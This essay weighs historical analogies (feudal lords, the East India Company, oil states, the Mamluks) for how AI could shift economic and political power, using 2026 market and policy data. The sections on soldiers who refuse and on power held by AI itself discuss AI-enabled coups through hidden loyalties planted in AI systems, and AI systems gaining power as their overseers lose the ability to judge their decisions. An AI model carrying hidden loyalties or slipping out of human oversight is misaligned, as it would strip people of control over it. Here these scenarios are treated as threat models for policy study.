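The East India Company conquered India with a mostly Indian army, and when many of those soldiers mutinied in 1857, Britain came close to losing the north of the country. Other rulers also depended on the people under them. Lords needed peasants to grow grain, planters needed people to pick cotton, and governments needed clerks to keep the tax lists. Several writers argue that AI could end this dependence, because it could eventually do the work of soldiers and clerks, not just weavers. If they are right, lords and trading companies are poor analogies for power gained through AI.

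### Why governments build schools

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. It suggests that it may matter even more that these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national output. Governments also depend on people, so one that wants taxes and capable soldiers has a reason to build schools, even if its leaders care little about children.

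In their argument, AI becomes cheaper or better than people at one job after another. Companies that keep people in those jobs lose business to companies that don't, so income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Workers lose the power to strike and much of their power as customers. The government then gets most of its taxes from AI companies and can use AI to replace officials and police, so it has less reason to educate its citizens or avoid angering them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their new wealth lobbying for laws that speed up the process.

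These steps could all happen, and people as a whole could lose influence, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would end poverty but leave people dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Early signs could also mislead. In their simple model, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

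In the milder outcome they describe, people remain comfortable but decide very little. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions now reach more people than before but who have little influence over the states they live in. In the worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, and humanity might die out. Although they argue that AI is new, their comparison for the milder outcome comes from colonial history.

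*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful because training models takes huge investment, imported chips and reliable electricity, all of which a depression or a wave of strikes could disrupt. People who expect to lose their influence also have a reason to use it while they still have it. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a slow change offers no obvious moment to act, and that a country that stopped would fall behind its rivals.

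### Soldiers who refuse

In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted a special unit of the KGB, the Soviet security service, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, was holding out. The unit's members refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A person trying to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a few people who controlled those systems might not need anyone else. The report describes three dangers: leaders might openly make such systems loyal to themselves, somebody might build in a hidden loyalty, or a small group might keep the most capable AI for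 its own use.

This differs from gradual disempowerment because somebody plans it and a few people end up in charge. It is also easier to guard against. Davidson and colleagues want AI in government and the armed forces to follow the law rather than any one person, outside experts to check systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to equally capable AI. Adopting such rules doesn't require settling whether AI will replace most workers.

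### Hammers and hands

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, focuses more on wealth. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless something like a war or heavy taxation interrupts it. The rich save more and get better returns on their money, so they own a growing share of capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other things used in production.

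Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer. When the number of machines grows faster than the number of workers, each new machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. This has limited the share of a country's income that goes to the machines' owners.

Economists measure the relationship with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily businesses can use capital in place of labour. In a standard model:

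Capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (capital ÷ labour)^((elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity)

Suppose capital earns a third of all income, half as much as labour, and the amount of capital then doubles while the number of workers stays the same. The result depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share of income after capital doubles |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
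| 2 | 41% |
| Unlimited (a machine can always replace a worker) | 50% |

In the last two rows, further doublings would push capital's share towards 100%. Albrecht reports in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put the elasticity well below one. Trammell and Patel agree, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. But they argue that if robots and AI could do every job, capital would no longer need labour and the elasticity would rise above one. Piketty's prediction would then come true for the first time.

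The wealth would be shared very unequally. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that it might reach 0.95 for incomes after full automation. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines and know-how that make their workers more productive.

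Historical estimates cannot show whether this will happen, because they are based on machines that needed workers. The argument also depends on automation being nearly complete. Trammell and Patel accept that if people remained essential for some important goods and services, demand for their work could soar, and labour's share of income might even rise. The outcome could therefore be very different if AI did 95% of the work rather than all of it.

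Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy than Kulveit and colleagues. Voters could redistribute income from robots more freely than wages, because this would not discourage hard work. But capital can move abroad. If one of two countries raises its tax on capital, an investor can put all new investment in the other. With a return of 5% a year, the second country would hold twice as much of that investor's capital as the first after about a decade, and with a return of 100%, after a year or less. Trammell and Patel therefore think only a global tax would work well, and they are not confident that governments will agree on one.

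### A government that lives on four companies

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) offers the closest thing to a precedent by comparing countries that depend on income from AI with countries that depend on income from oil. The resource curse is the claim that states with a large income from oil or minerals need their citizens less, and so answer to them less. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in schools, roads and wages for the same reason.

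Suppose a country has 10 million workers who earn $40,000 each, and four AI companies of equal size. The government's only income is a 25% tax on wages and on the AI companies' profits. AI then replaces 6 million of the workers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $400 billion | $160 billion |
| Tax on wages | $100 billion | $40 billion |
| AI companies' profits | $20 billion | $400 billion |
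| Tax on AI profits | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Total revenue | $105 billion | $140 billion |
| Extra tax if better schooling raises wages by 10% | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Extra tax if a data-centre subsidy raises AI profits by 10% | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue lost if one AI company leaves | $1.25 billion (1%) | $25 billion (18%) |

After automation the government is richer, but different policies pay for themselves. If the schooling and the subsidy each cost $5 billion a year, the schooling raises more revenue than it costs before automation and less afterwards, while the subsidy does the opposite. A minister who thought only about revenue would then close schools, build data centres and take seriously any company's threat to leave.

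The government can still choose to help the people who lost their jobs. Each used to take home $30,000 after tax, so replacing that income for 6 million people would cost $180 billion a year. If other spending stayed at $105 billion, the government would have to raise its tax on AI profits from 25% to about 61%. The companies could pay that and keep far more than they earned before. Whether the government could collect it depends on how easily the companies can move and how much the 6 million, who can still vote, can demand.

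Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

### Does oil make governments unaccountable?

The political scientist Michael Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews the evidence on oil, including much of his own research. He found that among 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960, or at independence if that came later, none with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic by 2006. A statistical summary of 29 studies also found that oil was bad for democracy.

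The usual explanation is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, while people who pay little tax demand less in return. A field experiment in Indonesia provides some direct support. People became more likely to monitor officials after a treatment about taxation, but not after one about windfall income. Ross admits that the international evidence for this explanation is fragile, partly because governments hide what they earn.

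*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, a 2011 paper by the political scientists Haber and Menaldo, challenged the idea of a resource curse. They suspected that countries with bad governments might end up relying on oil because few other industries could grow there. Using records going back to 1800, they compared each country with its own past, so that lasting differences between countries could not distort the result. They found no evidence that relying on natural resources made countries more authoritarian.

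Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that data from most of those years could not show a resource curse. Nobody produced oil before 1860, and a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often. Haber and Menaldo had also pointed out that most countries that relied on oil or minerals became more democratic over time, but Andersen and Ross answered that countries without oil had moved further and faster.

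This reply is convincing about the dates, though other things also changed around 1980. It narrows the claim considerably, because oil seems to have protected authoritarian governments only once they controlled the oil revenue. The evidence that oil harms democracies is weaker. Masi and Ricciuti found in *Oil discoveries and democracy* that the effect of a discovery varies by country, and that countries that were already quite democratic were not harmed.

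Guyana, where ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits in 2015, is a recent test of the resource curse. Oil now supplies over 37% of the government's revenue. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) found that oil had not caused the country's democratic troubles. The ruling party delayed an election and then refused for five months to accept defeat, but this began before oil production was fully under way. Swenson and Schmoll blame ethnic division, a winner-takes-all political system and parties with little commitment to democracy. They consider Guyana especially prone to the curse, but note that its oil is offshore, private companies run the industry and the country was a democracy when oil was found, all of which should reduce the risk. It is too early to know what effect the money will have.

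Rulers with similar oil incomes can also treat their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each received a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources in the two decades to 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while 109 infants per 1,000 births were still dying in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and Oman's rulers had faced one. Drago and Laine accept the example but doubt that fear of revolt will have the same effect with AI, because they expect AI surveillance and weapons to make revolts much easier to defeat.

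### Is AI income like oil income?

A rentier state relies largely on economic rent. The economist Hazem Beblawi's definition, which Ross quotes, requires the rent to come from abroad, to go directly to the state, and to depend on the work of only a few people. AI income fits the last condition well, since AI companies employ few people for their size. It fits the first only partly, because American AI companies sell a lot abroad but also sell to many American businesses, which need customers with money to spend.

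The second condition fits AI worst. The profits of American AI companies belong to their shareholders, and the government gets only taxes. In this respect AI looks more like the oil industry before the 1970s, when companies kept most of the money and Andersen and Ross found no curse. This is awkward for anyone who wants governments to take over AI companies and share the profits, because state ownership is what seems to have made oil money dangerous. Norway's government owns much of the country's oil industry, and Norway has not become less democratic, but it had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil.

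Norway may not be a good guide, though. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader objected that Norway and Congo, both examples in the essays, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The same reader thought Drago and Laine assumed that progress would stop just when AI could do every job but was not yet dangerous.

AI also differs from oil because a model loses value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one, and customers can run open-weight models themselves. If competition keeps prices low, most of the gains will go to the businesses that use AI and their customers, leaving less rent to fund a government. A government that depends on AI companies may also have less control over them than an oil state has over its wells, because a company can build its next data centre elsewhere. Drago and Laine add that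 oil states have a reason to develop other industries because they know their oil will run out, whereas AI will not.

### Power held by AI itself

In most feudal and colonial comparisons, AI takes the place of a mill, a field or an army that somebody owns and uses. Kulveit and colleagues also consider the possibility that a great deal of power passes to AI systems themselves. Suppose a shipping company lets an AI system choose its suppliers, set its prices and decide whom to hire. The directors read a weekly summary written by another AI system. They still own the company and can overrule any decision, but they hardly direct it, because they no longer know enough to judge the decisions, and because competitors that check less move faster.

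Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose that governments treat some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside people, the state and businesses. They describe an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers classify AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure and then apply the rules made for those things. Each classification leaves something out; product safety rules, for example, focus on particular uses and do little to address who controls the underlying system. *The Digital Gorilla* identifies five kinds of power that AI systems can have: power over money, knowledge, the stories people believe, official decisions and physical things. It calls for institutions that let people, states, businesses and AI check one another, much as courts and legislatures do.

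They do not claim that AI systems are conscious or should have the legal status of persons. Businesses and states aren't human either, and we still say they hold power.

The proposal is useful for cases like the shipping company, where nobody is really deciding, but it fits their present-day examples less well. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the bank chose the software, set its aims and can replace it. Calling the software a holder of power could help the bank avoid blame. A better test would be whether anybody could switch the system off without losing more than they could bear.

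History does offer one precedent for an instrument that became a ruler. The sultans of Egypt bought slave soldiers from abroad, called Mamluks, partly because men without local families or land would depend on their master. In 1250 a group of Mamluks killed the sultan, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. The sultans had wanted an army that did not need local people's support, which is also one attraction of an AI army. But the Mamluks were human, and as rulers they still needed Egyptians to grow food and pay taxes.

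### Forty years of electric motors

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI is so different from earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which brought sweeping changes but left people in control. They use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its near future and to recommend how governments should treat it.

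Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. Factory owners who first bought electric motors often put one where the steam engine had been. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they think more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because that would concentrate power.

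*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not make a technology normal. This is a good objection, and it especially helps the case made by Kulveit and colleagues, whose whole scenario is gradual. Slow change gives people time to adapt, but they can still lose influence during that time.

The disagreement is about whether people will keep the job of checking AI. The history of lifts suggests that this depends on trust and cost. Automatic lifts existed by the early twentieth century, but passengers did not trust them, so buildings kept human operators. In 1945, a strike by about 15,000 lift operators and other building workers brought much of New York's business to a halt. Owners then bought automatic lifts, the industry persuaded the public that they were safe, and the operators disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove AI's human supervisors in the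 same way, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the danger of mistakes, and the laws that follow from it, to keep them. Both could be right about different industries.

People would also keep some bargaining power if AI still depended on their physical labour. Electricians wire data centres and drivers deliver the chips, and either group could stop work. That leverage may last for years, but it mainly protects the people with those jobs, and it weakens as robots improve.

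People's consent may remain a source of power after their labor stops being one. An AI company's profits belong to its shareholders only because courts, police and other businesses accept that they do. Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that states rely mostly on willing obedience, since constant force is expensive. A legislature can change who owns an AI company without waiting for its workers to strike. The danger is that AI could make force cheap before voters act, which would let a government rule without their consent.

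### Were the people below always needed?

Claims that AI breaks with the past depend on a particular view of the past. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the more wrong Piketty was about earlier centuries, the bigger the change AI would bring. If he was right, AI would only speed up an existing trend. The worry about machines replacing people is also old, as Krugman (2026) shows in *Technology, Capital and Skills* with the example of Ricardo's change of mind in 1821.

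History only partly supports the common view that rulers treated people better when they needed them. The aftermath of the Black Death in England and the taxes of the age of mass armies fit this view, but American slavery and Russian serfdom do not, because landowners there needed people badly and held them by force.

Rulers have not always needed the people beneath them, either. In the early nineteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants because sheep paid better. In 1838, the United States army forced about 16,000 Cherokee west from their homes, mainly so that white settlers could have the land, and perhaps 4,000 died. These are closer precedents than feudalism for the fear that AI will leave rulers with no need for most people, since feudal lords usually wanted peasants to stay. AI would be new if it made nearly everyone unneeded at once. An evicted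 Highlander could look for work in Glasgow or Canada, where employers needed labour.

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that human workers might be replaced, as horses were by tractors. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, however, people can own shares in the companies whose machines replace them and vote to tax those companies.

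Black southerners provide the best evidence that people can gain rights while their labour is losing its value. In 1965, as machines were replacing them in the cotton fields, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which finally enforced their right to vote. Planters who no longer needed their labour had less reason to keep them powerless. But Black southerners had other bargaining power. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents made up most of the bus passengers, and the bus company lost much of its income when they boycotted it for more than a year from December 1955. People without wages would be less able to apply this kind of pressure because they would have less spending to withhold.

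## Where the analogies disagree and what the evidence shows

The historical analogies make different predictions about five questions: how AI companies get their income, who makes and enforces the law, whether the people on top still need the people below, whether the same people stay on top, and whether AI's customers can withhold their money and go elsewhere. The Montgomery bus boycott worked because passengers could withhold their fares and had other ways to travel.

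Hardly any writer has answered all five questions, so some entries in this table are only what the comparison implies.

| Reading | How is income taken? | Can users leave? | Who holds law and force? | Do those on top need those below? | Does position last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal | Mostly as charges on other people's work and sales | Perhaps in law, but at a ruinous cost | Companies, each over its own users | Yes, because users and sellers produce what the companies take | Yes, the same group stays on top |
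| Capitalist | As profit on sales, with competition pushing prices down | Yes, at a cost, and many do | The state, which companies lobby | Yes, as workers and customers | For owners as a class, though single firms rise and fall |
| Colonial | As data and cheap labour from poorer countries | One person can, but a whole country hardly can | Foreign companies and the governments behind them | Yes, but any one worker is easy to replace | Yes, the same countries stay on top |
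| Trading-company | From monopolies and powers that a government granted | Not where the company rules | The company, until the state takes its powers back | Yes, as soldiers and taxpayers | Until a crisis brings the state in |
| Oil-state | As rent, which the state taxes or owns | Only by emigrating | A state that answers less to its citizens | Less and less, because revenue comes from AI | Yes, while the revenue lasts |
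| No precedent | As returns to whoever owns the AI, with little human work | It hardly matters, since people have little to withhold | Whoever controls AI that can replace soldiers and officials | No | Perhaps permanently |

### Who pays AI companies, and for what

AI companies and the cloud companies behind them earn most of their AI income by selling computing power, use of a model, or a monthly subscription. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, and kept $17.8 billion as operating profit, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a report on the companies' results. Google's cloud business doubled its revenue to about $30.7 billion and kept 36% of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold $16.8 billion worth of AI in the same quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

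Data centre owners therefore earn the wider margins, and that is where Durand would look for rent. But a cloud company must invest far more in buildings and chips for each dollar of sales, so some of that margin is an ordinary return on investment.

Prices are falling in most of the AI market, whereas a lord with a milling monopoly had no reason to cut his. Developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, though prices of the most capable models followed no such trend. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for American businesses, saw the average price drop by 21% in a single month, its economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

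Users also seem to keep most of the benefit. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) used online experiments to estimate how much Americans would have to be paid to give up generative AI. The total was well above the industry's estimated American revenue. This counts against the feudal reading for now, but the figure also measures how much people would miss AI, and a supplier without rivals could try to charge them more because of it.

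The companies are meanwhile spending more than they take in. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after such spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

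Alphabet's capital spending came to 121% of its operating cash flow. It sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, but S&P expects the six biggest spenders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that seven companies have promised about $3 trillion more that does not yet appear on their balance sheets.

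Unlike the lords' castles in Durand's comparison, these data centres need customers to cover their costs. The capitalist reading best fits the evidence on income.

Commissions could change that. OpenAI and Google have already put advertising into their AI products, and in September 2025 OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT that charged merchants a fee on each sale. If developers came to earn most of their money from commissions on what their assistants persuaded people to buy, and could raise those commissions even while rivals offered equally good assistants, Varoufakis would have been right about where the business was going.

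### Three months behind

Open-weight models can hold down closed suppliers' prices only if they are good enough to replace closed models. In 2023 they were far behind. SemiAnalysis gives Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on four tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and looks up when a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

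These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Still, customers who can do without the newest model have a real alternative. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

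Kimi also complicates the colonial analogy. A country that wants to avoid American suppliers can now do so with little loss of quality, but mostly by using Chinese models. The country would then depend on China for the next version, though nobody could take back the parameters it had already downloaded.

Many consumers do leave. Mark Egan and three colleagues followed American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that only 20% to 45% of paying customers remained after a year, depending on the company, and that switching rose when developers released major models. Some of those who left may have stopped paying for AI altogether.

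YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* shows higher retention, with about 80% of people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude staying for six months. At that rate, about 65% would stay for a year. YipitData warns that it may miss some cancellations, so actual retention could lie between the two sources' figures.

The change has been large among software developers. OpenRouter is a marketplace where they can send the same request to models from many suppliers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites research showing that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025, even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23% of the traffic, although their total use had kept growing.

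OpenRouter's buyers chose it because they wanted to be able to switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that large companies switch more slowly once they have tested a model and connected it to their other software. *State of AI* (2026) concludes that price hardly matters, because models on OpenRouter that cost 10% less get only 0.5–0.7% more use. But that figure compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so it doesn't show what would happen if one supplier doubled its price.

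Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may be harder to leave than chatbots. They build up instructions, records and habits that work with only one supplier, so *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that switching can become harder even as tokens get cheaper. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August 2026 survey in which 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's tools for building agents had made them their main system, but only 17 of 45 had done so with Anthropic's. If most companies that run on agents stayed with their supplier for a year after a rival offered equal quality at half the price, their freedom to leave would have little practical value.

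At present, the developer is often the party that can't leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes billions for computing power while its own customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic therefore resembles a vassal in Ganshof's sense more than its users do, though it owes money rather than military service.

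### A fine worth eight minutes

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The legislature's original bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After technology companies lobbied against it, the governor signed a version that capped them at $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

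Other penalties have been much larger. 王 reports that in the same quarter Alphabet paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and Meta recorded $9.9 billion in costs related to lawsuits. Companies that could overrule governments would not pay such sums. This evidence also counts against Kotkin's comparison with King John's barons, although the European Union collected the fine and his argument is mainly about Washington.

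The American federal government has preferred to seek voluntary commitments from technology companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Six of them, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). It will be clearer whether the accord restrains any of the companies once an auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix.

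Companies also spend heavily on politics. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI president Greg Brockman, started a campaign group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that protests about data centres distract people from this kind of influence. But the money has not bought reliable results. Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November midterm elections and that groups favouring AI safety did well. The feudal analogy fits poorly here, because a company that ruled its users as a lord ruled his manor would not need to pay for election advertisements.

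Courts can also restrain the government when a company sues. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists a 27 August 2026 ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon that the supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation. The ruling may not have ended the litigation.

This evidence favours the capitalist reading over the feudal and trading-company ones. The clearest sign of a change would be an AI company openly ignoring a court order and a government allowing it because its own offices could not run without the company's models.

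### Clerks, engineers and labour's share

The best American evidence of job losses concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to follow employment after late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Employers may have stopped hiring beginners partly because interest rates had risen and technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for shocks to individual firms.

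Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to 2024, and ruled out an average effect of more than 2% on earnings or hours. Both studies predate AI agents that can finish a day's work alone, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the AI on sale in late 2026.

Labour's share of income has fallen, but AI cannot explain most of the drop, because most of it came before ChatGPT. In American business outside farming, workers received well over 60% of output for most of the late twentieth century and about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI companies' revenue is still small compared with total pay. Anthropic's third-quarter sales, multiplied by four, come to about $67 billion, less than half of 1% of what American employers pay their workers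 in a year. This comparison understates the threat to workers' pay, since an AI system can replace work that cost many times the system's price.

If AI replaces people quickly anywhere, call centres are a likely place. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October 2026, when engineering teams accounted for 72%.

The oil-state analogy also predicts that governments will come to depend on revenue from AI, but the US government is far from doing so. Taxes on personal income and wages supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2025, while taxes on all corporations together supplied less than a tenth. The government therefore still has a financial reason to want people to have jobs.

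None of this refutes the view that AI has no precedent, because that view allows for wages to rise at first. It would gain much more support if experienced workers in exposed occupations began to lose pay, in addition to beginners losing jobs, and if labour's share of income fell by several more percentage points within a few years while output grew.

### New leaders, same owners

In May 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses that use Ramp, by 41% to 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). By October, Kharazian's figures were 44.8% and 40.6%, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had reached 6.3%, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Valuations have moved even faster. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, up from $183 billion the previous December. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in value in one day in October.

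The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the leading companies had hardly changed in two years, and named Microsoft, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The report was wrong that no profitable use of AI was on the horizon, since Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But its list of companies has held up well. Apart from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, the firms that changed places in 2026 were mostly on it already.

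A hierarchy can survive turnover at the top. The historian K. B. McFarlane found that in late medieval England about a quarter of noble families died out in the male line every twenty-five years. Other families took over their land, and peasants still had lords. The important questions are whether the group at the top keeps its position as a whole and who controls it.

Very few people control Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's seven founders will together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company normally appoints most of the directors, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins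 Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

Capitalism has long allowed such arrangements. The Ford family has held 40% of the votes in the Ford Motor Company since 1956 with a much smaller share of the equity, but Toyota still took Ford's customers. A slump will be a better test than a boom of how secure the companies on AI Now's list are. If several of them failed and newcomers with different owners replaced them, the group would not be much of a hierarchy, but if the survivors bought the failed companies' data centres cheaply and then raised prices, it would look far more secure.

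### A tent-hire firm and its agents

Suppose a firm in upstate New York hires out tents for weddings. It has ten employees and runs its office on one AI company's agents, which answer enquiries, write quotes, schedule the crews and chase unpaid bills. It pays $4,000 a month for them, or $400 per employee. That makes it a heavy user but not an extreme one, since the median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee and those in the top tenth spend $801. The firm makes $14,000 a month before paying for AI.

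A rival offers agents that do the same work for $2,000. To move, the owner would have to copy the records, rewrite the agents' instructions and check for mistakes. If she spreads that cost over a year, the most she should pay her present supplier is:

Highest monthly bill = rival's bill + cost of moving ÷ 12 + monthly profit lost by leaving

| | Records are easy to move | Agents' memory stays with the supplier | Supplier's assistant also brings in customers |
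|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's bill | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of moving | $6,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Monthly profit lost by leaving | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Highest bill before she gains by leaving | $2,500 | $7,000 | $12,000 |
| Firm's profit at that bill | $11,500 | $7,000 | $2,000 |

If her records are easy to move, she is already paying too much and should switch suppliers. If she can't take the agents' memory with her, the supplier could raise its bill by three-quarters before leaving would save her money. That is unpleasant, but businesses have been stuck with old accounting software in the same way for decades. She resembles the kettle maker on Amazon only if couples find her firm through the supplier's own assistant, and she can check how close she is to that by counting the bookings that start there. Even then, competition may protect her, since a rival could offer to cover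 the cost of moving.

Her supplier also has some of a judge's power. Suppose its software wrongly suspects fraud and suspends her account on a Friday in June. On Saturday the crews do not know where to go, and weddings are ruined. The RAISE Act does not help, because it deals with catastrophic risks. She can sue on Monday unless the contract requires arbitration, but the contract probably limits what she can recover. A right to a quick appeal before any suspension would remove much of this power.

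According to Ramp's figures, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so the owner of a tent-hire firm with ten employees has little bargaining power over her AI supplier, which would hardly notice if she left. A trade association of tent-hire firms might do better, as the London merchants did when they jointly boycotted Abbot Samson's fair. Inside the firm, AI agents can replace the two people who used to answer the phone, but not the crews who put up the tents. The owner would have to take the crews' demands seriously in June, at least until robots can do their work.

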